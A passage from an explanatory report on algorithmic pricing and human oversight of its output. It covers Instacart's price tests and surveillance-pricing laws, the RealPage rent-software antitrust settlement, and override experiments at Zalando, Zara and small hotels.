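The investigation's most quoted number is that the tests could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. Instacart's website estimates that groceries cost $363 per person per month, or $17,424 a year for four adults, and 7% of that is about $1,220. (The basket totals printed in the report imply an average gap slightly above 6%, which would give about $1,100, but the report may not list every total.)

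The 7% is the gap between the most and least expensive baskets. For one household to pay $1,200 a year more than another, both would have to buy all their groceries on Instacart and face tests like these all year, with one always in the most expensive group and the other always in the cheapest. If each test randomly reassigns customers, most of that difference averages out. Instacart objected that the investigators had projected a year's costs from short tests of one atypical basket, and on this point its argument is stronger.

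Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the tests raised the average bill, because that depends on what prices would have been without the tests. Instacart said most customers saw the standard price. If the standard price of the crackers in Seattle was $4.89, the volunteers who saw $3.99 were getting a discount. The investigators used the cheapest basket as their baseline and reported that 92% of the Seattle shoppers would have paid more than its total.

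#### Were the prices random?

The investigators checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained who saw higher prices, and found only small differences that were not statistically meaningful. This fits Instacart's claim that it used no personal data, although a sample of 193 people spread over five tests could easily miss a modest effect.

The claim is also limited to item prices. Instacart told the investigators that brands using its advertising product may draw on behavioural data to decide on discounts and promotions.

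### Who stopped the tests

The investigation came out on 9 December 2025. House Oversight Democrats wrote to Instacart's chief executive, Chris Rogers. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded an end to the tests. Reuters' *Instacart Ends AI-Based Variable Pricing After Consumer Ire* (2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, had questioned Instacart about Eversight. Instacart first defended the tests publicly, then ended them all on 22 December.

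Schumer took some of the credit in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Instacart Ended All Item Price Tests*, while Instacart attributed the decision to customer feedback. Either way, the pressure came from outside the company. Neither Instacart's defence of the tests nor its statement ending them mentions an internal review of how customers would react. Instacart did ban the use of personal data to set item prices, which addressed one possible objection to the tests but still allowed customers to be charged different prices for the same item.

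It was also unclear who was responsible for reviewing the tests. Instacart said that ten retailers took part and that retailers control their own prices. But Target, whose stores were in two of the five tests, said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set prices on the platform. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added an amount to cover its own costs, and had been testing how much to add. Instacart was therefore the only company in a position to review the tests at Target stores.

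A reviewer who asked about trust would have had some warning. In 2000 Amazon apologised and paid refunds after customers discovered that it was testing random prices for DVDs. Instacart's own figures showed that retailers that charged the same online as in their stores had grown more than ten percentage points faster over the past year than those that didn't, and were better at keeping customers. Lower prices may explain much of the difference in growth. But that difference is several times the 1% to 3% that Eversight promised, so someone should have asked what customers thought of inconsistent prices.

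Checking individual prices would not have revealed the problem, because $4.79 is an unremarkable price for a dozen eggs. A new rule fixed it by requiring that people shopping for the same item at the same time from the same store see the same price. Grocers can still charge different prices at different stores, and personalised promotions can continue.

### Why buyers care what others pay

For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians in telephone surveys to judge business decisions. In one question, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% called this unfair. In another, a landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job nearby and so probably won't move, and raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned. 91% called this unfair.

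They explained the answers with the idea of a reference transaction, the usual terms a buyer feels entitled to. People generally let a firm pass on higher costs to protect its normal profit, but object when it uses its power over a buyer to earn more than that. If buyers are willing to avoid firms they consider unfair, fairness limits how much profit a firm can make, and pricing software that ignores fairness may miscalculate profit.

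On Instacart, the obvious reference is the price another shopper sees. The groceries and the store's costs are the same, so nothing justifies the difference to the person who pays more. Random assignment means that Instacart didn't single anyone out, but it doesn't explain why some shoppers should pay more.

Opposition to such pricing seems widespread. Money Digest's *Consumer Reports Investigation Says Instacart Might Be Charging You More* cites a 2025 Consumer Reports survey in which 72% of American adults rejected dynamic, algorithmic pricing for groceries. The survey is better evidence of whether people think the pricing is fair than of lost sales, because people who reject a practice in a survey may still shop where they find it.

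How a seller presents a price difference also affects whether people think it is fair. Kahneman and colleagues asked people about a car dealer facing a shortage. When the dealer added $200 to the list price, 71% thought it unfair, but only 42% did when the dealer raised the buyer's cost by the same amount by withdrawing a $200 discount.

### The case for charging people different prices

Many economists are less troubled by unequal prices because a discount for some people can bring in buyers who would be priced out if everyone paid the same, as in the invented shop with two prices.

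Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised pricing with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). They varied prices at random to learn how different customers responded, then used machine learning to set a price for each customer. Expected profit was 19% higher than with the best single price. Customers as a whole were worse off, but more than 60% benefited, because the software charged a minority much more and most customers somewhat less. ZipRecruiter's customers were employers, so the study doesn't show who would gain in a supermarket.

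Software that maximises profit charges more to shoppers with few alternatives. Poorer shoppers would gain from this if they were the most likely to walk away from a high price, as they often are. But a poor household with no car and one shop nearby may have fewer alternatives than a rich one, and so could be charged more. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* warns of this risk for grocery delivery in neighbourhoods with poor transport and few grocers.

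In any case, Instacart says it never used the practice this argument is meant to justify. A random price rise is as likely to affect a poor household as a rich one. Instacart's tests could have helped poorer buyers only indirectly, if grocers used the results to cut prices on the items those buyers need most. Instacart says one use of the tests was to find where to lower prices. But a grocer can use the same results to find where it can safely charge everybody more, as with the cereal at $4.50.

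### Disclosure rules and bans

American lawmakers have focused on prices based on personal data, which critics call surveillance pricing and the FTC calls personalised pricing. New York State requires many companies that set prices this way to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative doubts that the notice helps shoppers much, because they can't tell from it which data the company used or whether that data raised the price.

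The FTC began studying personalized pricing in 2024, but the Trump administration shelved the inquiry. In August 2026, the agency proposed a warning that companies may break the law if they don't disclose their use of personal data in pricing, as Hong (2026) reported in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of 'personalized pricing'*. The FTC said it could not ban the practice under its current powers, according to TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies that charge you*.

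Several states and cities have gone further:

- Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have passed bans. New Jersey's, signed in July 2026, came with a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026).
- Seattle banned the practice for groceries in the autumn of 2026.
- New York City's council approved a ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, noted that a similar state bill, passed in June, was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature.
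- California's bill passed both houses but missed the deadline for a final vote, as Novak (2026) reported in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*.

New York City's bill exempts genuine discounts and loyalty schemes. That fits the way people judged the car dealer, but it leaves a way round the ban. A shop can raise the price of a $4 item to $5 and then give selected customers $1 off, which creates the same price gap as adding a $1 surcharge for everyone else. Consumer Reports objected that the bill lets shops use purchase history to decide who gets a discount. A shop could, for example, withhold a discount on nappies from someone who often orders baby products in the middle of the night, assuming that a desperate parent will pay full price.

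The New York rules would probably not have stopped Instacart's tests if the prices were as random as the company says, because both the disclosure law and the city's ban apply only when personal data is used. Instacart's promise of equal prices also covers random differences, but it is a company policy that Instacart could reverse.

Equal prices are also much easier for outsiders to check. Volunteers with phones could establish within an hour that prices differed, but they could not see what information the software had used. Smalley notes that public evidence of surveillance pricing is limited, though many people believe that grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies use it widely. In late October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to document the data and tools behind their prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*,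 stresses that the orders are part of a market study and are not allegations that anyone broke the law. The companies have 45 days to respond, so their answers are due in mid-December.

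## Rent recommendations from RealPage: review designed to favour acceptance

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier of the software American landlords use to set apartment rents. Its programs recommended rents daily, and staff at each building could accept or reject them. In principle, this was stronger output review than at the British insurers or Instacart, because a person was supposed to look at the price before a renter saw it. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage, alleging that its software helped competing landlords keep rents high. They also alleged that RealPage had made its recommendations easy to accept and hard to refuse. RealPage denies wrongdoing and settled with the federal government in November 2025, before any trial.

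### How the software arrived at a rent

The case centred on two products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM). According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, both used confidential records from competing landlords. RealPage drew these records, which included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, from the programs landlords used to collect rent and manage leases. A third product, Lease Rent Options, relied on data that landlords typed in themselves.

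AIRM set prices by floor plan, a group of similar apartments in one building. One model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply, and two others predicted how likely current tenants were to renew. The software used these predictions to estimate how many apartments would become available and how many people would want them. It then recommended a rent based on these estimates, a curve showing how demand responded to price, and a target number of leases. Rules called guardrails could override the result.

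The proxy objective was expected revenue, which depends on both the rent and the number of apartments let. Revenue can rise while more apartments stand empty, as long as the rent rises proportionally more than occupancy falls. In an invented example, two landlords own identical buildings of 100 apartments on the same street:

| Own rent | Competitor's rent | Own apartments let | Own monthly revenue |
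|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,500 | 97 | $145,500 |
| $1,600 | $1,500 | 88 | $140,800 |
| $1,600 | $1,600 | 93 | $148,800 |
| $1,500 | $1,600 | 100 | $150,000 |

If both landlords move from $1,500 to $1,600, each earns 2.3% more, and the number of empty apartments on the street rises from 6 to 14. If only one raises the rent, that landlord loses money. Once both have raised it, either could earn another $1,200 a month by going back to $1,500 and filling the building. Competition normally brings rents down this way, so the higher rent lasts only if something stops the landlords from undercutting each other.

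The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software did this. Economists call such an arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes it as a central company (the hub) helping otherwise independent firms (the spokes) coordinate without dealing with each other directly.

Higher rents and more vacancies don't prove collusion. ProPublica's Heather Vogell reported in 2022 that RealPage's then chief executive, Steve Winn, had told investors about a large landlord that used to aim for 97% or 98% occupancy. Using the software, the landlord found it could earn more at 94% to 96% by charging higher rents. Its earlier rents may simply have been below the most profitable level.

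### What it took to refuse a recommendation

A property manager who disagreed with a recommended rent could keep the previous day's price or propose another. The complaint, reprinted on the US government's GovInfo site, alleges that RealPage discouraged managers from doing either. Managers could accept many recommendations at once, but to reject one they had to give a specific business reason. RealPage's pricing advisers reviewed these reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's superior. The complaint quotes a description of the advisers as a "check and balance" on property managers.

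RealPage also urged landlords to turn on automatic acceptance, which put a recommended rent into effect without human review if the change stayed within set limits.

RealPage employed people to check the reviewers of its software's rent recommendations, although companies usually present human reviewers as a check on the software. One of the software's developers told ProPublica that leasing agents had "too much empathy" compared with computer-generated pricing. RealPage's process treated an agent's hesitation to raise a tenant's rent as a pricing error, but the agent may be responding to something the revenue objective leaves out, such as the tenant's ability to stay in their home.

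Building owners had a legitimate reason to want such a process. They pay for the software to increase revenue, and staff may set rents too low out of habit or to avoid awkward conversations. Asking staff to justify overrides is an ordinary defence against algorithm aversion, and companies can measure whether overrides raise or lower revenue.

Besides protecting the owner from soft-hearted staff, pressure to accept can stop managers from undercutting the other building on the invented street. When both buildings charge $1,600, a manager who overrides the software and charges $1,500 houses seven more households and earns the owner more money. The override improves the proxy objective and helps renters. If pressure to accept discourages such overrides in both buildings, each owner may lose the gain from undercutting but keep the higher shared rent.

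A manager could not easily have recognised this harm. A rent of $1,600 looks reasonable beside a competitor's rent of $1,600, and the figures don't show that the same software may have recommended both. Managers could compare a recommendation with the local market, but the software had allegedly changed that market. The Justice Department alleged that more senior people at RealPage and the landlords understood that the software would align landlords' prices, and spoke of a rising tide lifting all ships.

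#### Limits that worked better upwards

Some of the alleged bias arose before a manager saw any recommendation. The software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' rents. It would not recommend a price below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling. The Justice Department called these a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling".

Another guardrail limited how far a recommendation could move from the previous day's. Suppose it allows rises of 2% a day but cuts of only 1%. If the best rent for a building goes from $2,000 to $2,200, the recommendation takes five days to reach the new level. If the best rent then falls back to $2,000, the recommendation takes ten days to come down. A manager who accepts every recommendation therefore spends more days charging too much than too little, even if the forecast is perfect.

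The software could also lower its target for the number of leases signed. If a building has ten apartments to fill and the target is only eight, the software can recommend a higher rent. The manager may see a rent that is sensible for that target without realising that the target was lowered.

### How often landlords accepted

Former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. RealPage has called such figures exaggerated and put acceptance at around half. Different definitions of acceptance can account for much of a gap like this. Suppose the software recommends $2,000 for each of five apartments, and the manager charges $2,000, $2,000, $1,990, $1,975 and $1,800. The acceptance rate is 40% if only exact matches count, but 80% if every rent within 2% of the recommendation counts.

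The acceptance rate also depends on which decisions are counted. A rate for new leases can differ from one that includes renewals, and a landlord that accepts recommendations automatically will have a higher rate than one whose staff look at every price.

Even a correctly counted rejection can hide the software's influence. Suppose the manager would have charged $1,850 for the fourth apartment without a recommendation, but charges $1,975 after seeing one of $2,000. The records show an override that lowered the rent by $25, although the recommendation raised it by $125. In the complaint, the Justice Department argued that the recommendations heavily influenced landlords' behaviour, which can be true even if many landlords changed the recommended rents.

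RealPage's lower figure is therefore weak evidence that reviewers protected renters. The higher figure doesn't prove automation bias, and neither does Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with VioGén. A better test would compare final rents with the rents managers wrote down before seeing the software's price.

### Effects on rents and occupancy

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, provides the most detailed estimate. They matched data on which management companies had adopted pricing software with rents and occupancy in individual buildings. Compared with other landlords in the same market, adopters raised rents and accepted lower occupancy when demand was strong, but cut rents and filled more apartments when demand was weak. Useful pricing software would have this effect even without collusion.

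They also found that rents were higher and occupancy lower where more landlords used the software. To distinguish better pricing from coordination, they modelled how renters choose between buildings and tested whether rents were more consistent with each landlord maximising its own profit or with users of the same software maximising their joint profit. Joint profit fitted the data better, and they estimated that this coordination raised rents by about $25 per apartment per month.

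The White House Council of Economic Advisers gave a larger figure in December 2024. It estimated that coordination through pricing software cost renters in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023, which implies about 4.5 million apartments.

*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that pricing software raises rents above competitive levels, though studies disagree about how much and by what mechanism. The evidence that rents rise seems stronger than the evidence on how much. Landlords who chose to adopt the software may have differed from those who didn't in ways the researchers could not measure. The test for coordination also depends on a roughly correct model of renters' choices. None of these estimates isolates the effect of the accept and override screens,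 so they cannot show how much lower rents would have been if managers had found it easier to reject recommendations.

RealPage argues that its software had the opposite effect. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman said that using confidential data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, because the rents tenants sign for are typically lower than advertised ones. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025) also reports the company's position that the data lowered rents.

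This argument has some merit. If a competitor advertises $1,700 but gives tenants discounts worth $100 a month, a landlord who sees only the advertisement may charge too much and lose tenants. But a landlord who knows competitors' actual rents can also see when a discount is unnecessary. Calder-Wang and Kim's results are consistent with both effects, since adopters cut rents in weak markets while widespread adoption was associated with higher rents overall.

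### How the settlement changed the review

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains an unusually detailed redesign of a human review process. Its main terms on software features are:

| Feature | New requirement |
|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must set its own limits, including the largest rise and the largest cut |
| Daily limit on price changes | The limit must be the same in both directions, at a percentage the landlord chooses |
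| Market floor and ceiling | Landlords must be able to let recommendations go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
| Target number of leases | The software may not reduce it, except for rounding |
| Rise in rent when a floor plan reaches its target occupancy | The calculation may use only the building's own data |
| Rejecting a recommendation | RealPage's products may not prohibit, discourage or impede it |
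| Incentives | RealPage may not require or reward acceptance, or reward its own staff for obtaining it |

The ban on incentives applied immediately, while RealPage had 180 days to make the other changes.

The judgment's terms on rejection and incentives directly address the reviewer's power and reasons to act. A RealPage adviser can still discuss rents with a landlord but no longer earns a bonus for getting recommendations accepted. However, the judgment lets landlords record in the software why staff rejected a recommendation, so landlords can still ask employees to explain each override, which is the kind of deterrent Sterz and colleagues warned about.

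The settlement also still allows automatic acceptance. A company with 20,000 apartments can set a maximum rise of 3%, switch the feature on and have nobody look at most rents. The settlement guarantees that the landlord, not RealPage, chooses the 3%. Choosing it is a limited form of review of the objective, since it puts a constraint on the optimiser. But the landlord has little reason to choose a constraint that protects renters at the expense of revenue.

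The equal limits remove a built-in bias against rent cuts. In the earlier example, a limit of 2% in both directions would let the recommendation fall from $2,200 to $2,000 in five days instead of ten. The rule on target leases is a more fundamental change, because it stops the software from raising revenue by lowering the number of apartments it plans to fill. The software can still recommend a rent that leaves some apartments empty.

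#### Competitors' data

Other terms restrict the data the software may use. It generally may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. The models may not identify local effects narrower than a state, and RealPage must stop surveying landlords for confidential information. There are exceptions. For example, if a new building has too little history, the software may use data from a building in another metropolitan area.

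The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how these terms would stop competing landlords from following common pricing rules, and questioned why landlords could still enter data on competitors themselves. The judgment prevents RealPage from passing one landlord's entries to another or training models on them, but its main ban on competitors' data does not cover data a landlord enters for its own use.

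The first objection matters even if every landlord obeys the data rules. Landlords of two neighbouring buildings can each give the same program their own records and the same public advertisements, and receive similar advice. Whether that raises rents depends on the program's rules as well as its data. The Justice Department addressed that risk partly through the changes to the guardrails. In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), the department considered eight submissions and stood by the settlement.

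A court-appointed monitor will check RealPage's compliance with the settlement for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The Justice Department can also inspect the company's code and documents showing how the software sets prices, access no property manager had. The monitor and the department will enforce the settlement's terms, not decide what rent would be fair.

Williams reported in *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage* that the settlement contained no admission of wrongdoing and no financial penalty. RealPage presented the settlement as government approval of changes the company had already made or planned.

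### Courts and state laws by December 2026

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It lasts seven years, though the Justice Department can end it after four.

The states' cases continued after the approval. RealPage argued that the federal deal left nothing for them to pursue, and a group of states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In separate litigation, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington State and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. The judge barred them from seeking compensation for residents because private settlements already covered those claims, according to Law360's *AG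 Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

Those private settlements provided money, which the federal one did not. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the Tennessee court had approved them in October. They cover people who rented apartments in buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants also denied wrongdoing in these settlements.

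Several landlords have also settled with governments. Courthouse News reported that Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, reached a court-approved federal settlement and agreed to pay nine states $7 million. The same nine states filed a consent judgment with LivCor in June 2026 (Colorado Attorney General, *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice*, 2026). In July, the Justice Department proposed terms for another landlord, Willow Bridge (*Proposed Final Judgment*, 2026).

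New York passed a law in October 2025 against software that coordinates rents between landlords, and RealPage challenged it in federal court as a restriction on free speech. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using shared pricing algorithms, in any industry, as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting an algorithm's recommended price, so a supplier can break the law by how it treats the person reviewing that price.

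## Fashion prices at Zalando and Zara: experiments on managers' overrides

RealPage's acceptance rates could not show the effect of property managers' overrides, because nobody knew what would have happened without them. Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion shops, measured this effect for its own prices by discarding some of its managers' overrides at random. The Spanish clothing chain Zara ran a controlled test of software that recommends clearance prices, and later recorded how often managers followed the recommendations. Both companies measured success in profit or revenue, so their results mainly show whether managers improve the proxy objective.

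### How Zalando sets a discount

Every product starts at full price. Later, an algorithm begins to set a discount of between 0% and 70%, which can differ from country to country. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, describe the weekly routine. (Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.)

1. A model forecasts how many units of each product will sell in each country at 15 possible discounts.
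2. An optimiser chooses the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target.
3. Constraints limit the result. Some reflect commercial strategy. Others, such as a maximum discount and a maximum price change per week, prevent drastic moves based on uncertain forecasts.
4. Category managers look at the prices and propose larger discounts where they disagree.
5. Pricing managers in each country approve or reject the proposals.

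In *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, Gouttes (2024) writes that the aim of pricing about 900,000 articles in 25 countries is profit over the whole year.

Category managers are fashion specialists. One may be responsible only for men's outdoor sportswear, and may notice that a style is going out of fashion before this appears in the sales data. Each override can only lower a price, and it sets the same discount in every country. An average category contains about 39,000 products, so managers choose the ones they think they can price better than the algorithm.

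The pricing managers who review these overrides approve or reject whole batches, which can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts fits their country's targets and don't look at individual prices.

Overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit, so those products had lower margins than the rest. The overrides weren't necessarily mistakes, because managers often step in when a product is selling worse than expected, and it might have earned even less at the algorithm's price.

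### Two experiments that blocked overrides

To measure the effect of managers' overrides, Zalando let managers propose discounts as usual but blocked the proposals for randomly selected products, which kept the algorithm's price. The category managers in the first experiment didn't know about it, so they couldn't change their behaviour in response.

Zalando randomised clusters of similar products instead of single items. If it had blocked the discount on one black boot and allowed it on another, some shoppers would have switched to the cheaper boot, and the comparison would have exaggerated the effect of the discount. Huelden and colleagues compared how each group's results changed once the blocking began, to account for existing differences between the groups.

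The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the commercial risk, Zalando included only the half of the overrides that it expected to perform worst. Its software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every override in the selected clusters, good or bad. Managers had made approved overrides for about 7% of the combinations of product and country. The table shows what blocking did to the products with overrides:

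| Overrides blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, half with the worst predictions | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | +14% | −38% | −12.7%, not significant |
| Second experiment, worse half | +14% | −21% | +10.5%, not significant |
| Second experiment, better half | +14% | −51% | −32.1% |

(The price changes are differences in logarithms. As ordinary percentages, they are about 36% and 15%.)

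Profit can rise this much while revenue falls sharply if the manager's price barely covers the cost. In an invented example, a jacket costs Zalando €48. At the manager's price of €50, Zalando sells 100 jackets and makes a profit of €200. At the algorithm's price of €68, it sells only 35 but makes €700. Revenue falls by about half and profit rises by 250%. The figure of 237% is large partly because the starting profit was small. With the overrides in place, some of the products in the first experiment made a combined loss.

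#### Why the two results agree

The first experiment seems to show that managers should leave prices alone, and the second that their overrides do no harm on average. The results differ mainly because Zalando blocked different overrides. The first experiment tested only those with poor predictions. The second also blocked good ones, and the profit lost by doing so offset the gain from blocking the bad ones.

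Within each experiment, the ranking also helped predict which overrides would be profitable. In the first, blocking the overrides ranked worst raised profit, and blocking those ranked just above them produced a gain 58% smaller. In the second, blocking the better half of all overrides clearly reduced profit.

The experiments agree less well on how much blocking overrides raises profit. The worse half of the overrides in the second experiment should resemble those in the first, yet blocking them raised profit by only 10.5%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The overrides in the first experiment were much deeper discounts, which probably explains part of the gap.

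The average change in profit in the second experiment was not statistically significant, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%, so a company that blocked every override could lose a good deal of profit. Across the whole assortment, including the many products without overrides, profit and revenue both fell by just under 4%, and neither change was statistically significant.

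#### Selective blocking

Huelden and colleagues suggest that Zalando keep the overrides that are predicted to be profitable and block the rest. But if the software can predict that a manager's discount will be profitable, it is puzzling that it didn't choose that discount itself.

The researchers attribute good overrides to constraints that kept the optimiser from making the same changes. Suppose boots are discounted by 10% and the forecast favours 50%, but the optimiser can change the discount by at most 20 percentage points a week. It stops at 30%, while a manager who knows that the boots are out of fashion can go straight to 50%. The limit exists because the forecast might be wrong, but here the manager's independent judgement is a reason to trust the forecast. They attribute bad overrides to overconfidence and to applying the same discount in every country, such as 40% where 15% would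 have cleared the stock. The experiments didn't test these explanations directly.

Theory also suggests that people add most where the algorithm has a specific weakness. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a manager who caps the algorithm's price. For example, a petrol station's software recommends $5.10 a gallon, but the manager caps the price at $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. If the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the manager's rule doesn't, the cap usually adds nothing once there is enough data. The cap can help when the algorithm ignores competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted records. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2020 field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, in which merchants' changes to a planning system's advice lowered profit overall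 but raised it for growing products with little sales history.

CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises research showing that overrides also change the demand data from which an algorithm learns. If managers always cut boots to half price, the algorithm gets no new evidence about how the boots would sell at a 30% discount. A two-week comparison can miss this effect.

The short duration also affects the profit results, because Zalando wants profit over the year and the experiments measured about two weeks. In the jacket example, the higher price leaves 65 jackets unsold. If Zalando later clears them at €40 each, it loses €520 on them and ends up with €180 in total, less than the €200 it would have made at the manager's price. Huelden and colleagues don't say whether their profit figure puts a value on unsold stock. If it doesn't, the experiments may undervalue managers'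 price cuts that were meant to clear a surplus. The measure used to judge the reviewers would then have an error of scope like the one in the shop with two prices.

### Zara's managers wanted to sell everything

Zara holds a clearance sale of about two months after each season. A manager for each country revises the prices, usually every week, and may cut them but not raise them. Zara sells whatever remains to wholesale buyers, sometimes by weight.

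Before 2008, Zara's managers estimated how long the remaining stock would take to sell at its current rate, and cut the price if that was longer than the rest of the sale. Zara then developed software that forecast demand and recommended the prices that should bring in the most revenue. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) reports a controlled experiment in all of Zara's Belgian and Irish stores, where the new process increased clearance revenue by about 6%.

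Zara extended the software to other countries but left the final decision to the managers. It expected them to follow the recommendations, because the pilot had gone well and their bonuses depended on revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined what happened in the winter sale of 2010:

| Managers of | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
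|---|---|---|---|
| 34 countries with Zara's own stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| 22 countries with franchises | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommended cut was zero, while managers' median cut was about 20%.

The pattern of overrides suggests that managers were still trying to sell out. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week that a product line would need to sell out made managers about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the recommended price, and made the average deviation from that price about 11% larger.

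Selling everything and earning the most revenue are different goals. Suppose a store has 100 coats. At €40 it sells 70 for €2,800, and a wholesaler buys the other 30 for €2 each, for a total of €2,860. At €25 it sells all 100, which looks like success, but it earns €2,500, or €360 less.

The managers had replaced the software's proxy with their own. Robodebt's staff had a target from management, but Zara set no target for the share of stock to sell. Paying managers for revenue didn't change the habit. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think one reason was the screen, which copied the layout of the old reports and showed stock and sales speed most prominently. They acknowledge that they cannot prove from sales records what the managers were thinking.

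Workload affected the two groups of managers differently. In countries with Zara's own stores, each additional price decision in a product group made an override 2.6 percentage points more likely, perhaps because managers fell back on their old habit of merging price levels to simplify the job. For franchise managers, each additional decision made an override 1.5 points less likely, which suggests they left more of the harder work to the software. A heavy workload can therefore make reviewers more averse to an algorithm or more likely to accept its output uncritically.

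#### Changing the screen

Zara made two changes to get managers to follow the software more often. In 2011 it began to show them their clearance revenue as a share of what the stock would have been worth at full price. This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the recommendations. In 2012 it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. The current figure probably meant little to them until they could compare it with the previous year's.

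Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this may be ordinary fluctuation, since people at either extreme tend to move towards the average anyway.

Zara introduced both changes everywhere at once, so the estimate relies on managers of its own stores as a comparison group. Those managers had helped to design the changes and may also have responded to them. If they did, the true effect was larger than the estimate. After the changes, managers still followed less than 70% of the recommendations on average.

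The revenue gain from the extra adherence is less certain. According to IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), managers who deviated more often from the recommendations earned less revenue. But erratic demand in a country could cause both more overrides and worse sales. The experiment in Belgium and Ireland is better evidence that the software's prices raised revenue.

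### Hotel managers who rarely acted

The problem in small hotels was mostly that managers didn't respond to the recommendations, whereas at Zara it was how they responded. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels over about 14 months, using data from the company that supplied their pricing software. The hotels had about 50 rooms each, and their managers spent only a small part of the week setting prices.

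The software changed its recommendation for a given room and date about once a week, while managers changed the price about once every 35 days. They disregarded most of its advice by leaving the old price in place. When they did update a price that had previously matched the recommendation, they copied the new recommendation exactly about 85% of the time, so counting only these updates would overstate how often they agreed with the software.

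Garcia and colleagues used a model to estimate what this cost. Compared with never changing prices, the managers' updates removed only 1% to 2% of the expected loss from wrong prices. Letting the software set prices directly would have removed 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that improvement would have come from changing prices more often. These figures rely on the model's assumptions about how managers decide, and no hotel actually let the software set its prices.

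Garcia and colleagues had no access to the algorithm, but they also infer from managers' behaviour that it exaggerates price changes. By their estimate, when the best price rises by 10%, the recommendation rises by about 12%, because a bigger change is more likely to make a busy manager act. Managers seem to expect this. When they set a price by hand, they move it only about 73% as far as the software recommends. If the software does exaggerate, the 85% of updates that copy the recommendation put an exaggerated price change into effect.

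Hotel managers strongly preferred copying a price, which takes one click, to working one out by hand, which suggests that they were mainly saving effort. They might also have had a good reason to leave prices alone, since guests may dislike frequent changes. But Garcia and colleagues point out that guests can't tell which way a price was set, so a manager worried about guests would avoid both kinds of change equally.

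### Pharmacy managers who raised prices

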